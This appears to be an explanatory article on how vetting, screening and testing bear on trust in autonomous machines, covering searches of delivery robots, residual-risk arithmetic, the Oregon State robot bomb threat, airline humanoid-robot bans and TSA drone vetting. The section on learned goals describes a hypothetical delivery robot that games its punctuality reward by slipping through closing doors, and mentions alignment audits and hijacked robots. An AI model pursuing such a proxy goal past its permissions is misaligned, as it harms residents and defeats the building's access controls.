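# Trust between humans and autonomous machines: how vetting, screening and testing establish confidence in a system's intentions

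## What is being checked when an autonomous machine is vetted?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle, drone or software agent that chooses its actions with little or no human direction at the time. Such machines now arrive at places that control entry, such as office lobbies, airports, public roads and company networks, and somebody has to decide whether to admit them. Several checks inform that decision. Vetting means investigating the background of a machine, its maker or its operators before granting access. Screening means examining the machine and whatever it carries for forbidden items, usually at the entrance. Engineers also test how reliably a machine works, and AI safety researchers have begun to investigate what an AI system is trying to do.

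In a simple case, a guard at the front desk of an office building must decide whether to open the door for a delivery robot. Someone on the sixth floor has ordered lunch, but the guard cannot look inside the robot because its compartment opens only from the customer's phone, and there is no driver to question.

Delivery robots are becoming common. *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that robots from a company called Coco carry Thai food, ice cream and groceries in Washington. When such robots go wrong, people nearby may be unable to tell why. *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (Geo.tv, 2026) describes how a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in June 2026, past officers who were warning it to turn back. The police were investigating a possible weapons incident. No operator was present, so they had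 to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away. A DoorDash spokesperson said that the robot had done exactly what it was trained to do. That may well be true, but it would have been little help to an officer trying to tell whether the robot had a routing problem or someone had sent it there deliberately.

### Where a harmful intention can lie

The guard may worry less about a clumsy robot than about a malicious person using it as a carrier. In that case the robot works as designed and its maker is honest, but the sender has replaced the noodles with a bomb. The danger is in the payload (what the machine carries) rather than in the machine itself. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested a similar decision at two Harvard dormitories, where a small wheeled robot asked passers-by to let it in, sometimes with a box of cookies on top and the branding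 of a fictional delivery firm. They chose the setting with real threats in mind, since Harvard had received several bomb threats in the preceding four years. They also point out that a robot need not move to be dangerous, because someone could leave it at the door with a note asking a resident to take it inside. Checking for a hostile sender means searching the payload and any cavities in the machine that could hide one.

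A search does much less against a maker or an intruder who controls the software. The compartment may hold only lunch while the camera sends video of the sixth floor to someone outside. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers took control of commercially available robots, including household and surgical ones. In their own experiment, the robot may have seemed to act alone, but a hidden researcher was driving it and receiving live sound and video. Anyone who had searched its box would have found cookies. The useful checks against this danger are vetting the companies and people behind the machine and inspecting its software and the defences around it. A hijacked robot can still work reliably for the hijacker, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats security separately from reliability. It defines security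 as protection against deliberate subversion and malicious access, and reliability as the degree to which a system performs its specified functions consistently, under specified conditions and for a specified time.

A system can also learn a harmful goal when nobody involved means any harm. Developers of machine-learning systems run a training process that adjusts the system until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing out every behaviour by hand, and the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. If a developer rewards punctual deliveries, the robot might learn to deliver punctually where it has permission to go, but it might equally learn to slip through closing doors behind residents because that gets the food upstairs sooner. Inspecting the payload, confirming that the software is what the company shipped and vetting the employees would all find nothing wrong.

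A system's intent is the goal that best explains and predicts what it does. This definition does not assume that the system has a mind. If "get upstairs through any open door" predicts a delivery robot's movements better than "deliver where permitted", including in buildings it has never visited, then getting upstairs is its intent. An alignment audit investigates whether an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

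These sources of danger can combine. A hostile company can train a hostile goal into its product, and an intruder can replace one set of learned behaviours with another. Permission to enter is a separate question. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reported that only one person in the dormitory experiment considered whether the robot was authorised to enter. A guard should ask this too, but a genuine order from the sixth floor shows only that someone expects a robot, not what the robot is carrying, who controls it or what it has learned to do.

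### Trust, reliance and managed risk

Whether the guard trusts the robot by opening the door depends on how trust is defined. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on an expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Under this definition, people can trust only when they have something to lose. The paper was about managers and employees, but its definition became the most widely used, according to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people come to depend on machines.

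The definition also applies only to an identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Mayer and colleagues observe that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. This raises the question of whether a delivery robot is more like an employee or the weather. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine at all, and a later section covers their arguments.

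Lee and See drop the condition. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. This definition suits a pilot using an autopilot, but Booth and colleagues noticed that it suits the guard less well, because a robot at a secured door is not there to further the goals of the person who opens it. They were more interested in overtrust, which they describe as an unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive and carries no risk. In all these accounts, to trust is to accept vulnerability because of a positive expectation, and "trust" will have that meaning from here on.

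Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the expectation that a thing will work, whatever its motives. It often accompanies the attitude of trust, but either can occur without the other. In an example from Lee and See, an operator trusts an automated controller but has no time to switch it on. If a manager has ordered that delivery robots go straight up, a guard may rely on them daily without trusting any of them.

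Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of the machine and the people behind it that make trust warranted. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) call autonomous systems trustworthy when their design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. They add that people will trust a system to behave safely only if they can see that it does, so a safe machine may go untrusted. The dormitory experiment shows the opposite error, in which a box of cookies was enough to get a robot through a secured door. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is.

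The guard can also manage the risk, for example by having the robot wait in the lobby until the customer comes down, or by having a colleague escort it. Risk management means choosing measures that make harm less likely or less severe, until someone with the authority to decide accepts the remaining risk. The guard can do this without having a good opinion of the robot. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues argue that employees may cooperate with a coworker they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves them less vulnerable and with little need for trust.

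They are equally firm that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which is why nobody brings him any. A robot that follows every resident through every closing door is also predictable, but that doesn't make it trustworthy.

However, Mayer and colleagues warn that under strict supervision, observers may attribute good conduct to the supervision and learn little about the person. The same holds for a robot that has only ever crossed the lobby under escort. Its record is better evidence of how robots behave under escort than of what it would do alone on the sixth floor, which the guard would need to know before dropping the escort.

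In their model, a person compares trust with perceived risk and goes ahead when trust is greater. A check can therefore help by giving the person grounds to trust the machine more, or by reducing the risk so that less trust is needed. Many checks do some of both, which is one reason people so readily call a machine trusted when its risk has only been managed.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

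Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of the grounds for trust and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the perception that the party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. A kind mentor who does not understand the company can wreck a protégé's career. A brilliant, principled mentor with no attachment to the protégé may tell the firm about a mistake the protégé confided, because the firm would benefit from knowing.

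A reliability test measures ability, and only in the domain tested. If a robot has crossed ten thousand kerbs without falling over, that does not show whether it can use a lift. Consistent behaviour is also some evidence of integrity, but Mayer and colleagues point out that a party can be consistently self-serving.

If a search bears on any of the grounds for trust, it bears on the sender's benevolence. A bomb in the compartment is nearly conclusive evidence against that benevolence, but a clean compartment is only weak evidence for it, because a searcher would find nothing on a given trip from nearly any sender, friendly or not. A search is useful mostly as risk management, because it takes away an opportunity to do harm.

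An alignment audit examines the benevolence and integrity of the system itself, as far as those terms apply to a machine. Benevolence is an awkward fit because in the original model it involves a personal attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé, and an audit need not assume that a robot has one. The auditor can still check whether the goals that explain the system's behaviour take into account the welfare of the people it meets. Integrity is easier to apply, because the auditor can check whether the system keeps to its stated rules when breaking them would earn it a higher score.

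However, an audit of this kind compares the system with its developer's intentions, whereas integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires principles that the trusting person accepts. Suppose a company builds a robot to map offices on behalf of a competitor. An audit that looked only for unintended aims would pass the robot, because mapping offices is what its developer intended.

This is why the people behind the machine also need vetting for benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when the evidence comes largely from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the parties deal with each other. A guard who has never seen this model of robot is at the start of that relationship, and the available evidence is a certificate, a company's reputation or a colleague's word. The reliability of each depends on the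 inquiry behind it.

### What a passed check is worth

Any check can miss a dangerous machine or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous machines that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless machines that fail. With a given instrument, lowering one rate usually raises the other. For example, if a guard sets a scanner to react to fainter traces of explosive, it will miss fewer bombs but stop more harmless bags.

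Neither rate tells the guard what the guard wants to know, which is how likely it is that this robot, having just passed, is dangerous all the same. That probability is the residual risk. It depends on the base rate as well, meaning how common the threat is among all the machines checked. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three quantities. In words, it takes all the machines that would give a certain result and asks what share of them is dangerous. With *b* for the base rate, and the upright bar read as "given":

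P(threat | result) = *b* × P(result | threat) ÷ [ *b* × P(result | threat) + (1 − *b*) × P(result | no threat) ]

For a pass, P(result | threat) is the miss rate and P(result | no threat) is one minus the false-alarm rate. For an alarm, P(result | threat) is one minus the miss rate and P(result | no threat) is the false-alarm rate.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that 100,000 robots come to the door and one in 1,000 carries explosives. The search misses 10% of the dangerous robots and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 100 dangerous robots, 90 set off the alarm and 10 pass. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, 4,995 set off the alarm and 94,905 pass. A robot that passes therefore has about a one in 9,500 chance of being dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the search. A robot that sets off the alarm is dangerous less than 2% of the time. This is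 itself a hazard, because guards will learn that most alarms are false.

If one robot in ten carries explosives and the search stays the same, an alarm is right two times in three, and a robot that passes is dangerous about one time in 87. A detection rate quoted without the base rate is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust a pass.

The arithmetic also applies to only one threat at a time. A search that lowers the chance that the robot carries explosives to one in 9,500 leaves the chance of an intruder in its software about the same, unless the two dangers tend to occur together. A second search may not reduce the risk as much as the first. If both use the same scanner and a certain kind of packaging defeats it, the second search will also miss explosives packed that way. An attacker who knows this will choose that packaging, and the real miss rate will then be higher than the one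 measured on ordinary test items.

For learned goals, the first difficulty is the base rate, *b*. Senders differ from one another, so *b* can measure how many in 100,000 are hostile. But a fleet of 100,000 delivery robots may run copies of a single trained system, and then a harmful goal is likely to be present in all of them or in none. In that case, *b* is someone's estimate of the probability that this one system has learned the wrong thing, and observers who start from different estimates can draw very different conclusions about the residual risk from the same passed audit.

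## How is a robot, drone or driverless vehicle searched for weapons and explosives?

Guards and screeners mostly search a machine and its payload with X-ray imaging, trace detection, dogs, and inspection by eye and hand. Security services developed these methods for luggage, parcels, vehicles and people, each of which a robot resembles a little.

### What each method detects

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through an object and measures how much of it reaches the detectors on the far side. For a uniform material,

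I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam going in, I is the intensity coming out, x is the thickness of the material, and μ is a number that depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. Metal has a high μ, so a gun or a knife stands out and a screener can recognise its outline.

Explosives have no typical outline, so scanners have to detect the material itself. Most common explosives consist largely of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, like food and many plastics. Many scanners measure X-ray absorption at two energies. Materials absorb low-energy X-rays more strongly than high-energy ones, and the difference is greater for heavy elements, so the scanner can estimate an average atomic number. It colours the picture accordingly, usually orange for organic material and blue for metal. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes images from many angles and builds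 a three-dimensional picture, from which software can calculate the density of each item. The software raises an alarm when density and atomic number both fall in the range of known explosives. Some groceries fall in or near that range, which causes some false alarms.

Trace detection looks for residue. People who handle explosives tend to leave particles on whatever they touch next. An officer wipes a surface with a swab and puts the swab into an ion mobility spectrometer, which heats it until the residue evaporates and then gives the molecules an electric charge. An electric field pulls these charged molecules, or ions, along a tube of gas. Small, compact ions get through the gas faster than bulky ones. In a tube of length L with a field of strength E, an ion arrives after a time

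t = L ÷ (K × E)

where K is the ion's mobility, which depends mainly on its size, shape and charge. The trip takes milliseconds, and the instrument compares the arrival time with those of the explosives in its library.

Such an instrument can respond to billionths of a gram, so it will also respond to innocent residue, such as traces of a heart patient's nitroglycerin or of some fertilisers. Dozens of customers may touch a delivery robot's lid in a week, and any of them could leave such residue. An alarm shows that the surface probably carries a certain substance, but someone still has to find out why. A clean swab shows only that the officer picked up no detectable residue from the part they wiped.

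A detection dog smells the vapour that explosives and their ingredients give off. Trainers reward the dog for finding particular substances until it gives a fixed signal, usually sitting down, whenever it smells one of them. Unlike a swab, a dog can cover a large area quickly and follow a scent to its source. Nobody has to open the object. But dogs tire, and they can pick up cues that their handlers do not mean to give. Dogs trained to find explosives also do not detect other weapons, such as knives.

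Manual inspection means opening the machine, looking inside and, if necessary, taking parts out. It is the only one of these methods that can find any kind of forbidden item, provided the inspector recognises it. It is also slow, and when there is a serious chance of a bomb, specialists would rather start by learning what they can from a distance.

### Why machines are awkward to search

In an X-ray of a suitcase, a large battery wired to a circuit board can be a reason to look more closely, but every robot contains that combination. A robot's batteries and motors are also dense, so they absorb much of the beam and leave dark areas in the image. The screener has little idea what the inside of a given model should look like unless the maker has supplied a reference image.

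Removing the battery and examining it separately would help, but some designs don't allow this. The travel blog View from the Wing reports that the battery in the current humanoid robot from the company Figure is a structural part of the torso. The locked compartment of a delivery robot poses a similar problem, because a guard needs the customer or the operating company to open it.

Screening a robot can also involve questioning the person who brings it. In May 2026 Aaron Mehdizadeh, who rents out robots for parties and conventions, took a 3.5-foot humanoid called Stewie through an American airport. By his account, Stewie went through the X-ray machine. Frommer's *Southwest Airlines Bans Robots from Flights Following 'Stewie' Incident* (2026) quotes him as saying that an officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, gave him "a pretty hard time".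 He explained the robot, spoke to a supervisor, and got through. If Stewie had walked up to the checkpoint alone, the officers would have had only the X-ray, and no person to describe the machine, answer for it and face the consequences of lying.

Software may not be able to take the owner's place here. According to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*, United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block customers' AI agents from making reservations. The airline said, among other things, that an AI agent cannot declare on a passenger's behalf that the passenger's bags contain no banned substances. A delivery robot could play a recording declaring its compartment free of explosives, but the recording would be only as trustworthy as whoever made it.

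Driverless vehicles present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Guards at a checkpoint, border or military gate usually look under a car with mirrors or cameras, and may lead a dog around it. Some border crossings have X-ray or gamma-ray scanners big enough for a lorry. But much of the routine depends on the driver, who shows papers, explains the journey and opens the boot. Few published procedures deal with a vehicle that has no driver. The operating company would have to answer questions and unlock the doors remotely, and the guard would need some way to confirm that the person answering worked for the company. Guards can, however, scan an empty vehicle with a stronger beam without exposing anyone to radiation. A drone that has landed and been switched off is easier to search, since screeners can treat it much like a parcel. The next section covers the security rules for drone deliveries.

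### The bomb threat at Oregon State University

In October 2023, Oregon State University had about 75 delivery robots on its Corvallis campus, all from Starship Technologies. On the 24th, somebody threatened to put a bomb in one. The Oregonian's *OSU student from Newport arrested in robot bomb threat* reports that a first-year student made the threat in reply to one of Starship's Instagram posts, and that his father called it a bad joke. *Do Not Open Robots*, from the unofficial Campus Alert Archive, says the university's public safety department learned of the threat at 11:51 a.m., but news reports from the time do not confirm this.

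The student newspaper, The Daily Barometer, reported events as they happened in *Public safety notifies OSU personnel of Starship robot bomb threat*. The public safety department sent its alert at 12:17 p.m.: "Do not open robots. Avoid all robots until further notice." The university cancelled all outstanding food orders. At 12:57 the department announced that it was isolating the robots remotely in a safe location. At 1:15 people could still see robots along one street, and officers had closed a nearby intersection. KGW, a Portland television station, reported that a technician began to examine the robots around this time.

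The university gave the all-clear at 1:40 p.m., 83 minutes after the alert and before the inspection had finished. Its message, quoted in Associated Press' *Person suspected of making food delivery robot bomb threat at Oregon State* (2023), told people to resume normal activities and added that "Robot inspection continues in a safe location." The inspection ended at about 2 p.m., according to The Oregonian. Later that afternoon the department said in an email that a bomb-detection dog had checked all 75 robots and that none contained an explosive device. By then police had arrested the student, who, according to his father, had phoned the university himself when he learned of the alert. The university expected deliveries to resume at 4 p.m.

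When the emergency was declared over, a dog was still looking for the bomb. The isolation had already removed most of the danger, because a bomb in an empty, guarded place would have hurt few people. The police may also have had reason to think the threat was a joke. In the terms of the previous section, the university managed the risk first and only later obtained good evidence about the payloads.

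The robots were also easy to isolate because they could drive themselves away, so nobody had to carry 75 possible bombs across a campus. This depended on the operators' control of the fleet, which the threat had given them no reason to doubt. If the student had claimed to have taken over the robots' software, telling the robots to drive somewhere quiet and wait would have been much less reassuring.

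### How much an alarm or a clear result is worth

Most searches are not prompted by a threat. Suppose one machine in a million carries a bomb, and a search detects 95% of bombs but raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless machines. These figures are invented, but they are not biased against the search. Bayes' rule gives the following results for 20 million machines.

| | Alarm | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
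| Machines with a bomb | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless machines | about 400,000 | about 19,600,000 | 19,999,980 |

Therefore, only about one alarm in 21,000 is genuine, and a guard could respond to alarms for an entire career without encountering a real threat. A clear result lowers the risk from one in a million to about one in 20 million, as the buyers of the search hoped it would.

The usual solution is to search each machine that sets off an alarm a second time, using another method. If the second search has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will clear all but about 8,000 of the 400,000 harmless machines and confirm 18 of the 19 bombs. An alarm from both searches is then right about once in 440 times, which is still poor but workable for a bomb squad. Reducing false alarms usually has a drawback, which here is that the second search wrongly clears about one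 more bomb. Two bombs now get through instead of one, so the chance that a cleared machine is carrying a bomb doubles to about one in 10 million.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is a specific threat. If the officers at Oregon State had thought there was a one in 100 chance that one of the 75 robots held a bomb, each robot would have had a one in 7,500 chance of holding it. About one alarm in 160 would then have been correct, compared with one in 21,000 in the routine search. Clear results on all 75 robots would have reduced the chance of a bomb anywhere in the fleet from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. But with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the officers should have expected one or two false alarms. The real dog's error rates are not public, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

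These results depend on the error rates, which can be much worse in the field than 5% and 2%. Evolv Technologies makes walk-through detectors that use AI to pick out weapons so that visitors don't have to empty their pockets. CBS News' *Minnesota State Capitol's new security system uses AI. Here's how it works* cites a BBC report of walk-through tests in which Evolv's system missed 42% of large knives. If one visitor in 10,000 carries a large knife, a clear result from a detector with that miss rate lowers the chance that a visitor has one only to about one in 23,000. The detector may do much better on guns, because a scanner's error rate can vary with the kind of weapon.

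CBS News also describes a school where the system missed a seven-inch knife and an attacker then stabbed a student. Officials made the detector more sensitive, and false alarms reportedly rose by 50%. This illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing the earlier false-alarm rate or how many more knives the new setting caught. In the example above, a 50% rise would take the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% and add 200,000 false alarms. That increase might be acceptable if the detector then caught most of the knives it had been missing, but not if it caught only a few.

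These numbers are for knives carried by people and should not be applied to explosives in robots. Manjeet Rege, who directs a centre for applied AI at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, told CBS News that such detectors analyse the shape, density and material of objects and match them against learned examples. A system that has learned to find metal on human bodies may well react to any robot that walks through it. If it gives an alarm for every robot, then P(alarm | threat) and P(alarm | no threat) are both 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a threat after an alarm is then the same as the base rate, so the guard learns nothing from the alarm.

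### Why US airlines banned humanoid robots

Airports have the most experienced screeners, and in 2026 a few robots arrived there as passengers. The airlines' reaction was not a judgement that robots are a security threat, though it is easily mistaken for one.

On 30 April a humanoid robot called Bebop boarded a Southwest Airlines flight from Oakland to San Diego. McGreal (2026) reports in *Airline flight delayed for bizarre reason as humanoid robot triggers safety query* that Bebop weighed 75 pounds and, with its case, exceeded the airline's 100-pound limit for carry-on items, so its handler bought it a seat. After boarding, the crew asked about the battery, found it was larger than permitted and had the handler remove it. The flight left about an hour late. Bebop had earlier flown from Dallas to Oakland without trouble, which suggests that the check depended a good deal on which employees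 happened to look.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Airline Passengers and Batteries* allows passengers to carry lithium-ion batteries of up to 100 watt-hours (Wh). A battery's capacity in watt-hours is its voltage multiplied by its rating in amp-hours. Batteries from 101 to 160 Wh need the airline's approval, and anything larger is forbidden, apart from special provisions for mobility aids. The FAA is concerned about thermal runaway, in which a battery overheats uncontrollably. Damage, overcharging or a manufacturing defect can cause it, and it can start without warning.

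Few humanoid robots have batteries small enough to come near these limits. View from the Wing calculates that the battery documented for one popular model, the Unitree G1, holds about 421 Wh (46.8 volts × 9 amp-hours). The battery in Figure's robot holds 2,300 Wh, more than fourteen times the maximum.

Mehdizadeh therefore fitted Stewie with a special battery, which he said was 94 Wh, before flying with it from Las Vegas to Dallas on Southwest. The flight went smoothly, and passengers took selfies with the robot. Within days Southwest banned such robots anyway; NDTV dates the announcement to 15 May. Southwest Airlines' *Can I bring a robot onboard?* excludes human-like and animal-like robots from the cabin and checked baggage, "regardless of size or purpose". It defines these as robots designed to resemble or imitate a human or an animal in appearance, movement or behaviour. Other robots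 may travel if they fit in a carry-on-size bag and meet the battery rules.

Three more airlines followed over the summer:

| Airline | Ban | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | May | Compliance with its rules on lithium-ion batteries |
| Delta | June, described as temporary; small toy robots exempt | Safety of customers and employees; batteries over the watt-hour limit |
| United | 23 July | A "proactive" step, partly because of batteries; no specific incident |
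| American | 17 August | A review of safety risks, including large lithium-ion batteries |

CBS News' *Airlines are banning humanoid robots from flights. Why?* and Delta's own baggage page give the reasons for the Delta and United bans. CultureMap's *American and Southwest airlines ban humanoid robots as passengers* quotes an internal memo that gives American's. According to the memo, American had no known events involving a humanoid robot on its flights. If staff discover one after check-in, they are to follow the FAA's procedures for undeclared dangerous goods, which also apply to unlabelled shipments of flammable liquid.

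*Another Day, Another Banned Item on Southwest Airlines* (SharonKurheg, 2026) quotes Mehdizadeh's objection: "We didn't break a single FAA rule." He also compared Stewie's battery to a laptop battery, which Southwest still allows, and the comparison is fair if the 94 Wh figure is correct. View from the Wing observes that Southwest banned Stewie even though its battery complied, and that United's rule would forbid a human-shaped shell with no battery but might allow a box-shaped machine with a permitted one.

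A spokeswoman for Southwest told CultureMap that the policy covers all such devices regardless of size "to eliminate confusion". This is reasonable, because a gate agent can see that a robot looks like a person but cannot see its battery's capacity, and checking Bebop's had kept a full aircraft waiting. Shape is a crude but quick test for an oversized battery, and most humanoid robots that fail it would have failed the battery test too, though Stewie was an exception. View from the Wing adds that a 75-pound machine could become a projectile in turbulence and that its motors might start by accident, neither of which a smaller battery would prevent.

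Ravinder Dahiya, a roboticist at Northeastern University, told CBS News that he did not oppose the bans on safety grounds but that researchers sometimes have to travel with their robots to demonstrate them. View from the Wing also predicts problems involving disabled passengers. Delta Air Lines' *Automotive, Household & Personal Electronic Items* states that humanoid robots are not assistive devices. However, US rules define an assistive device by what it does for the passenger, and a future robot that guides a blind traveller would seem to qualify.

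These bans address a physical hazard rather than anyone's intentions. Delta mentioned "security risks" alongside safety, but tied them to the battery's capacity. A lithium-ion cell with a manufacturing defect can catch fire whatever its owner intends, so the airline would take the same precautions even if it knew that every passenger meant no harm. Stewie had already passed the screening for hostile passengers, in which TSA officers X-rayed it, questioned its owner and let it go to the gate. The airlines' rules also offer no protection against a hostile controller, since a small, box-shaped robot with a 90 Wh battery would satisfy Southwest's policy no matter who had written its software.

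## How are the people, companies and software behind a machine vetted?

A search of a delivery drone can show that it is carrying lunch on one flight, but not what it will carry on the next or where it will go. So security agencies also want to know who packs the drone's boxes and who at the operating company decides where it flies.

### The people around a delivery drone

In August 2025 the TSA and the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight. Companies currently need special permission for such flights. Under the proposed rules, which would form Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations, a drone would follow a pre-programmed route with no pilot steering it. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a flight coordinator would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's licence.

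TSA would run background checks, which it calls security threat assessments, on these coordinators and on the operations supervisor, who is responsible for a company's safety and security. According to Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, the checks would also cover anyone with unescorted access to the drone, its cargo, its controls or its flight path. TSA reasoned that a person with bad intent in one of these positions could use a drone to attack civilians or carry prohibited cargo over a city.

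In a 2023 proposal for transit and railway staff, TSA described a Level 2 assessment as a terrorism watchlist check and an immigration check, and Level 3 as the same plus a criminal record check. The drone proposal calls for "up to" Level 3 but does not define the levels, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Securing the Skies* (2025).

For Level 3, an applicant would probably go to an enrolment centre to prove their identity. TSA sends the applicant's fingerprints to the FBI, which reports any matching criminal record, and to a Department of Homeland Security biometric database. Each vetting programme has its own list of disqualifying crimes, and a crime counts only if the conviction or the release from prison was recent enough. TSA keeps checking names against the watchlists after a person has passed. Anyone who fails can seek redress. TSA estimates that each assessment would cost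 $244 in fees and take about an hour and a half.

These records describe a person's past, so the check mainly catches people the authorities already have reason to suspect. In an invented example, 20% of the people who would sabotage a delivery have a disqualifying record, as do 3% of harmless applicants. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is a saboteur by 0.80 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.82. If one in 100,000 applicants is a saboteur, then about one in 121,000 of those who pass is a saboteur. A scanner that finds 95% of bombs cuts the risk to about a twentieth, and a records check could match it only if nearly all saboteurs had records.

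This calculation leaves out deterrence, since some people with something to hide will not apply. It also leaves out having everyone's name and fingerprints on file, which helps the police find a culprit afterwards. Both reduce risk and are good reasons to run the checks, but neither shows that the people who pass mean well.

Companies that deliver packages would also need a TSA-approved security programme, on top of the FAA's permission to fly. Crowell & Moring say the programme could include keeping unescorted people away from the drones, screening cargo for dangerous items and appointing a security coordinator. The FAA calls this a "limited" programme, a term already used in TSA's rules for aircraft operators. Under those rules, an operator with a limited programme has to carry out only selected provisions.

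TSA has not settled the details. According to its *Notice Soliciting Representatives for Technical Roundtables on Security of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the agency will ask drone operators about their current practices at closed meetings after the final rules come out, and some of those practices may already be good enough. Participants will have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a list of security measures, but a guard who receives a drone may learn little more than that its operator has an approved programme. The guard would not have even that information about the delivery robot in the lobby, because Part 108 covers only aircraft.

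### Would a restaurant have to vet its cooks?

A delivery drone's cargo usually starts out on a shop shelf or in a kitchen, where many people have unescorted access to it. The Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, therefore told the agencies that the number of people covered was "practically limitless". In its comment, quoted in Commercial UAV News, the group mentioned pharmacy and restaurant staff, package handlers and even members of the public at the delivery point. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint in *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter* (Crenshaw, 2025) and questioned whether TSA had the legal authority for its proposal. In *Balancing Security and Scalability*, Zoldi reports that a speaker on an industry panel pointed out that a shop might have to vet its teenage part-timers.

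For a restaurant with 30 employees, the fees would total $7,320 and the appointments would take 45 hours. The restaurant would need a new assessment for every replacement, and restaurant workers change jobs often. The Alliance added that many cargo loaders at airports do not undergo checks at this level, and neither do the drivers who deliver groceries by road.

The industry also argues that these employees could do little harm. Companies told Zoldi's panel that the people who load their drones do not know where a package is going and cannot change the route. Crenshaw asked TSA to exempt anyone in that position, as well as anyone who does not work for the drone operator.

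This is a good argument against treating a cook as a possible hijacker. It is weaker against poison or a bomb, because a cook who wants to hurt a stranger does not need the address, and a cook with an accomplice can have the accomplice place the order. However, the same cook could tamper with an order delivered by bicycle, and TSA does not vet cooks for that, so it needs to show how the drone adds to the danger. It answered that "no guardrails exist" to restrict where a drone travels. That is a reason to vet anyone with access to the controls, but it is hard to see how it applies to someone who packs food, especially as the FAA would have to approve where the drone flies.

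Amazon, which runs its own drone deliveries, objected that criminals are unlikely to seek a government permit in order to smuggle something. That is probably true of people who might start a drone company, but TSA also worries about someone who takes a job at an honest one. Airlines for America, which represents the major US airlines, supported TSA's involvement.

TSA's proposed rule covers only unescorted access, so a shop could let unvetted staff handle the cargo while a vetted colleague watched. TSA could narrow the rule further by requiring vetting only for the employee who inspects and seals each box.

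The final rule is late. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making the text public. According to Commercial UAV News (2026), an FAA official told a trade conference in September that the process was at the "10-yard line" and that he hoped for a final rule by the end of the year. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule, which AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* describes as still under review at the White House.

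TSA will issue its own rule on vetting and security programmes, and in September it wrote that it was still finalising the requirements. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, who said that what is already public is "very much what's coming". But TSA belongs to a different department, so his comment is not a promise to a restaurant owner about background checks.

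### Excluding robots by country of origin

TSA also asked commenters whether it should vet the people who own or control a drone company. For ground robots, the US government has taken a blunter approach, judging companies by where they build their machines.

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) describes advanced robotic devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models of listed equipment cannot get it.

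This judgement came from a group of agencies convened by the White House, which had sent the FCC its determination the day before. By law, the FCC can change the list only when national security authorities tell it to. The agencies concluded, in reasons quoted in the FCC's public notice (2026), that dependence on foreign robots was a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security. They also warned that attackers could manipulate a networked robot's data and movements, and that hostile actors could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

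A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, which the FCC calls a conditional approval, by submitting the information listed in the government's guidance. The Department of War then evaluates whether the device poses the risks described in the determination. The department can approve a single device or a whole class of devices, which can then receive FCC authorisation as before.

The listing does not affect robots that people already own. It also does not stop importers and shops from selling models that the FCC authorised before the listing, or federal agencies from buying and using foreign robots. The exception for authorised models may not last. Foreign drones went on the list in December 2025, and Mondaq's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026) describes an FCC proposal from the following July to stop the import and sale of some that it had already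 authorised.

Until drones were added, every entry on the list named a company, such as Huawei or Kaspersky. The entry for robots names no company. The FCC confirms that the entry identifies robots by where they are made, so even a company with a clean record needs an exemption if it builds its robots abroad.

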